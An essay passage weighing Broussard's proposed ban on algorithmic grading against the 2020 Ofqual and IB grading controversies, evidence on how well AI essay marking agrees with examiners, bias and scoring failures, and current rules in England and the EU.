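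Ofqual's model made results less equal between richer and poorer students than schools had proposed, but slightly more equal than in the 2019 exams. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that Ofqual's adjustments cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points for poorer students and 8.34 for richer ones. The gap between the two groups had been 7.7 points in 2019. The grades schools proposed, called centre assessment grades, would have reduced it to about 4.3 points, but the model raised it to 6.4.

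Ofqual's explanation, quoted in Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020), was that richer students' results were already high, so schools had less room to be too generous to them. This is plausible, particularly because the pattern reversed at A and A*, where richer students lost more than poorer ones, as Ofqual pointed out in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020).

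Ofqual's test is reasonable evidence that the model did not make existing gaps much worse. But the standard for the test was the gaps of 2018 and 2019, so a model that reproduced them exactly would pass. The test therefore cannot be used to rebut Broussard's objection that the past results were themselves unequal.

### The reversal of 17 August

In the days after the results came out, many students protested in London and other cities. On 17 August, the day the IB released its own revised grades, Ofqual told the exam boards to give each student the higher of her calculated grade and her centre assessment grade. Ofqual later acknowledged in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that calculated grades "did not command public confidence". In September its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised to the House of Commons education committee and said it had been a mistake to believe that the public would ever accept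 calculated grades.

The reversal brought back the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. Since no student could finish below their centre assessment grade, at least 13.9% of final grades were A*, and at least 37.7% were A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019. The true figures were slightly higher, because students kept the model's grade if it was better than their centre's.

Students in larger classes had the most to gain from the change, as those in the smallest classes already had their centre assessment grades. Compared with the calculated grades, the final grades helped poorer students more at C or above and richer students more at A and A*. Ofqual found in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020) that calculated grades would have kept the differences between groups closer to those of past years, but that the clearest effect of the final grades was to raise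 results for everyone.

The reversal helped students less at schools that had already lowered their teachers' grades to match past results. These students' centre assessment grades were no higher than the model's, so receiving the higher of the two gained them little, while students at schools that had graded more generously moved ahead of them.

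## Whether the 2020 failures justify a rule against algorithmic grading

Broussard blames failures like those of 2020 on technochauvinism, and she proposes a rule that algorithms should not assign grades. The explanation and the rule need separate tests, because officials with no special faith in computers could still have chosen a method that nobody should use again.

### Whether technochauvinism explains the decisions

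Gary Smith, an economist who has written three books about the dangers of AI algorithms, thinks critics misdescribed the English case. In *Don't blame AI for the A-Levels scandal*, published by Oxford University Press, he argues that AI algorithms typically search for patterns that help them reach a goal, such as winning at chess. Ofqual chose the adjustment itself, deliberately lowering grades to allow for generous teachers and to keep 2020 comparable with 2019.

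Smith compares this to his time on a university admissions committee. One professor wrote every year that an applicant was his best student in 30 years. The committee discounted the praise but accepted that the applicant was the best from that school that year. Ofqual treated teachers' judgements in much the same way, so the basic idea doesn't require faith in computers. But the committee could also look at the applicant's own test scores, while Ofqual used students' GCSE results only to predict totals for a class. Smith concedes that Ofqual's method hurt outstanding students at weaker schools, and that its exception for small classes favoured elite schools.

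Broussard could reply that it doesn't matter whether the model was AI, because she is criticizing excessive trust in computation, and people can trust a spreadsheet too much. Smith's point about purpose is harder for her to answer. If the government wanted stable grades, a committee of examiners given the same instruction would have had to lower about as many grades as the formula did. Technochauvinism therefore isn't needed to explain why so many students got lower grades, though it could still explain why officials thought a formula could decide which students should get them.

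Internal papers from spring 2020 would be the best evidence of why officials chose the models. Broussard would be right if they assumed that a formula must be more objective than people, but technochauvinism would be a poor explanation if they compared the models with other options and rejected those because of time, cost or grade inflation. The public evidence is mixed. Ofqual wanted to hold exams, but it went ahead with a model that its own tests had shown would get many individual grades wrong.

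Human Rights Watch explains the IB's decision differently, saying that the IB defined its problem too narrowly, as how to award grades as if 2020 were a normal year. It suggests that the IB could have graded students' actual work on a generous curve, used practice tests, or asked universities to be flexible about final grades. An organisation could overlook these options because it was attached to its usual standards, even if it didn't think computers were better than people.

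Public opinion can't settle the question either. Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023), in *The algorithm will screw you*, analysed the grammar of 18,239 tweets about the A-level results to see whom people held responsible. Twitter users blamed the algorithm, the government and Ofqual, and rarely the students. The researchers also found that the wide range of phrasings obscured who was to blame. A sentence like "the algorithm took my university place" doesn't mention who chose the algorithm. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, similarly blamed a "mutant algorithm". The tweets show whom people blamed but not why officials acted as they did.

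### Predicting an exam and marking an essay

Broussard's rule covers much more than the 2020 models. Taken literally, it would stop a machine from scoring a multiple-choice test. It would also forbid England's remedy, which gave each student the higher of two grades, and the generous curve that Human Rights Watch proposed, since both are algorithms. She probably doesn't object to all of these, so the rule needs narrowing. The most useful distinction is between predicting the result of an exam nobody sat and AI marking, in which software scores work a student has produced.

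Her strongest objections are to predicting grades. Without exams, the models had to rely partly on how other students at a school had done, and better software could not have supplied the missing exams. A prediction is also unlikely to reflect a student who would have done much better than expected. Neither objection applies to software given only a student's essay, since a brilliant essay from a school with poor results can still get full marks.

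Other objections do apply to AI marking. Software trained on essays marked by people can learn the markers' prejudices. Opacity may be a bigger problem than it was in 2020, because anyone with the data could work through Ofqual's formula by hand, but nobody can do that with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Broussard's claim that algorithms can't grade essays also applies directly, but whether it is true depends on how well they grade them.

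### Broussard's test of a Google model

Broussard has also tested generative AI, though on summarising rather than grading. For her 2025 thesis, she uploaded *Artificial Unintelligence* to Google's NotebookLM, which then used the Gemini 1.5 model, in October 2024 and asked it to summarise each chapter. She judged some of the summaries close to adequate, but they were repetitive, and their footnotes linked to unrelated parts of the book. She concluded that such models "produce mediocrity, not excellence".

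Broussard's best example is a passage about kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom each week. The model's summary turned this into children collecting "pocket money". She explains that the model produces the most likely next word, and "pocket money" is a much more common phrase than "pocket data". If a model marking an essay made the same kind of mistake, it could misread an unusual idea as a familiar one, and this would most harm students with original ideas.

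But this extrapolates from Broussard's criticism of generative AI, which she does not seem to have applied to grading. Summarising a book is a different task from judging an essay against a mark scheme, and Gemini 1.5 is far behind current models. Her test is a reason to check how AI handles original work, but it is not evidence that AI marks badly.

### How AI marks compare with human marks

Recent comparisons of AI and human marking have produced conflicting results. In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reported that researchers had found large language models could not be relied on to indicate student performance accurately. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* (2026) describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses.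 The association, which promotes technology in assessment, does not name the project or the model.

Whether 91% agreement with examiners is good depends on the questions. If 85% of students get a one-mark question right, software that gave everyone the mark would agree with examiners 85% of the time. On a long essay marked out of 30, 91% exact agreement would be remarkable.

Generous marking is not a serious problem if it is consistent. If AI gives every essay five marks too many, an exam board can subtract five. Wetzler and colleagues found a more awkward pattern in 2024, according to Ohio State University. AI was often too lenient on weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. Suppose examiners would give three essays 40, 60 and 80, and AI gives them 50, 60 and 70. The order is right, and the board could recover the examiners' marks by doubling the difference between each AI mark and 60.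 But this would also double any random errors, so an essay that AI had marked 3 too low would end up 6 too low. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Human markers are not perfectly consistent either. Researchers at EDHEC Business School, writing in Ambition (2025), were satisfied with their early results partly because experienced teachers often differ slightly on open-ended answers. One of them, Emmanuelle Deglaire, later graded 600 assignments from her law courses with an AI tool tailored to her curriculum.

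It is right to compare the AI's disagreement with examiners to the examiners' disagreement with each other, but both have to be measured on the same essays. If two examiners typically differ by four marks, and the AI differs from each of them by about four, it is roughly as reliable as another examiner. Even then, the AI's errors could fall mostly on the same kind of student, and the average would not show it.

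There is some evidence of such patterns. In *Racist, Robotic, and Random*, Furze found that AI feedback varied when he changed a student's name to one associated with a different culture or race. He also describes research by Warr, Mishra and Oster, who found that changing "classical music" to "rap music" in a student's answer consistently affected the feedback from several models. Furze calls his test a very simple demonstration. The music test is better evidence because only one word of the answer changed.

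So removing a student's name and school from an essay may not be enough to prevent bias. This supports Broussard's concern about AI marking, although teachers' grades can be biased too. AI is easier to test for bias because researchers can give it thousands of pairs of nearly identical essays, which a human examiner would soon notice. But a bias in one widely used model would affect every student it marked, whereas the biases of many examiners might partly cancel out.

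### A scoring failure in Massachusetts

High average agreement can also hide serious errors in a few cases. Massachusetts uses AI to score essays in its state tests, the MCAS, and in 2025 about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received the wrong score (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The state blamed a temporary technical issue. It said the issue affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

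Massachusetts had adopted automated scoring with some care. Officials told the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) that a pilot on one essay from the 2017 tests had shown very high agreement with expert scorers. They then expanded the trial to nearly 400,000 responses from 2018. In 2025, people also scored 10% of the essays as a check.

If the state chose that 10% at random, the sample would have included about 140 of the faulty scores. But they would have been among about 75,000 essays, so they would have lowered the overall agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. A check like this can easily miss a rare fault unless someone also investigates individual large discrepancies.

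A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match her students' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of them. Two scores were off by one or two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7 and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor rescored the affected essays, and the state said the issue was resolved by early August, before families usually receive their full reports.

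This correction was possible because there were essays to reread. In 2020 a teacher could suspect that a student's grade was wrong, but there was no exam paper to check it against.

### Teachers who grade with AI and teachers who do not

Jen Roberts, an English teacher in San Diego, thinks AI makes her grading fairer. In Scientific American's *After teaching for 30 years, Jen Roberts has found an unlikely ally*, she says she grades each piece herself, then uses AI as a second scorer and looks at the work again if they disagree. She says "I have more concerns about human bias" than about AI bias, and cites a University of Michigan study in which students whose names came late in the alphabet got lower grades, probably because teachers get tired.

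Roberts adds that the AI often recommends a higher grade and she usually finds it is right. It may be correcting for her tiredness, but if AI tends to mark generously, it would often recommend a higher grade anyway. She could find out by checking whether the AI's suggestions exceed her own grades by more for the essays she grades last than for the ones she grades first.

Masheika Allgood, an AI ethicist and former teacher, wants teachers who use AI to know what they might give up. *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students’ Work* (Allgood and Aniefuna, 2026) describes how she gave her seventh-grade students diagnostic tests, analysed the results herself and planned her lessons around them. By the end of the year, all of her students had passed the state exam. One teacher's success can't show that the grading was responsible, but she plausibly learned things from the students'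 work that a score would have left out.

This is a good reason for teachers to read their own students' work, but a weaker one for keeping AI out of national exams, where examiners never meet the students and can't use what they learn from the work to teach them. So a rule for classrooms could reasonably differ from a rule for exams.

### Appeals, explanations and human review

Regulators could require safeguards instead of banning algorithmic grading, and the IB's model lacked several of them. In *What Happens When AI is Used to Set Grades?*, Evgeniou, Hardoon and Ovchinnikov (2020) pointed out that the IB had kept an appeals system that assumed students had written exam papers. They warned against delegating life-altering decisions to AI without considering how people can appeal results that look wrong. Human Rights Watch added that the IB refused to explain or reproduce its calculation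 for any student's grade, which made mistakes hard to contest.

Better appeals might not have fixed the 2020 models, however. If Ofqual's model gave a student a C, she could show that she deserved a B only with evidence from her own work. If that evidence was good enough to overturn the model's grade, it would have been fairer to use it for everyone from the start. This is a strong argument for applying Broussard's rule to grade prediction. The argument doesn't extend to AI marking, because an examiner can settle an appeal by rereading the essay.

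Publishing the method also helps, but only if people see it before grades are issued. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm?*, argues that the "critical audience" that formed around the A-level results is a more effective safeguard against bias than making algorithms easier to explain. That audience formed after students received their grades, partly because Ofqual published the full details only on results day. If Ofqual had released them in June, teachers could have pointed out that a school with no past A* grades would probably get none in 2020.

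Publication would achieve less with a language model. The American University in Cairo's *The Dangers of using AI to Grade* argues that generative AI can't tell a user how it reached a mark, and that the reasoning it displays is largely performative. This matters less if a person can reread the work. Auditors can also look for bias without understanding how the model works internally, as in the "rap music" test. Broussard's own support for audits therefore fits AI marking quite well.

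Human review is the most obvious safeguard, but reviewers may trust the AI too much. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and a colleague gave 1,300 teachers identical student work with a deliberately incorrect grade, and attributed the grade to either AI or another teacher. When the grade was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger if teachers thought AI had assigned the grade, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the grade was too lenient, the attribution made no statistically significant difference.

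This looks like technochauvinism on a small scale, since the teachers challenged the same unfair grade less when they thought a computer had produced it. The reason is less certain. Silicon Canals reported that teachers' views of the grader's ability seemed to account for much of the effect, but the researchers asked about those views only after the teachers had made their decisions. Accepting the grade may have led teachers to think better of the grader.

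Reviewers can avoid this problem by marking the work before they see the AI's mark, as Roberts does. But if they do this for every essay, the AI saves no marking time. Checking only a sample saves time but can miss rare faults, as it seems to have done in Massachusetts. The project that the e-Assessment Association describes sent responses to a person when the AI had low confidence in its mark. This is a sensible compromise, but it won't catch errors in marks that the AI gives with high confidence.

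A complete ban on AI marking seems too strict. There is a good case for keeping people responsible for marks in important exams and letting AI check their work. The case for banning algorithms that predict grades is much stronger than the case for banning AI marking, at least where a student's grade depends on the results of other students at her school.

### Current rules in England and the European Union

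Ofqual's regulations already prohibit using AI as the sole marker of students' work. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that it had written to all awarding organisations, including the exam boards, in September 2023 to tell them this. One reason is that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, so even a perfectly accurate AI would not qualify. Ofqual was also worried about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency.

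Ofqual repeated this position on 14 January 2026. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson write that AI is promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". They want separate evidence for each use, because marking a maths exam is very different from marking an English one. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 and wrote in its announcement, which appears in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

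The European Union's 2024 AI Act also does not ban algorithmic grading. It classes educational grading as high risk, according to the training company AI CERTs, so these systems have to pass strict assessments. Like Ofqual's rule, the Act is closer to Broussard's advice to audit technology than to her rule against using algorithms for grades.

Ofqual's rule on AI marking would not, by itself, prevent a repeat of 2020. It applies to the marking of students' work, and in 2020 there were no exam papers to mark. Ofqual also distinguishes AI from statistical modelling, so a formula that predicted grades from a school's past results could fall outside the rule, even though Broussard objects to that use of algorithms most.
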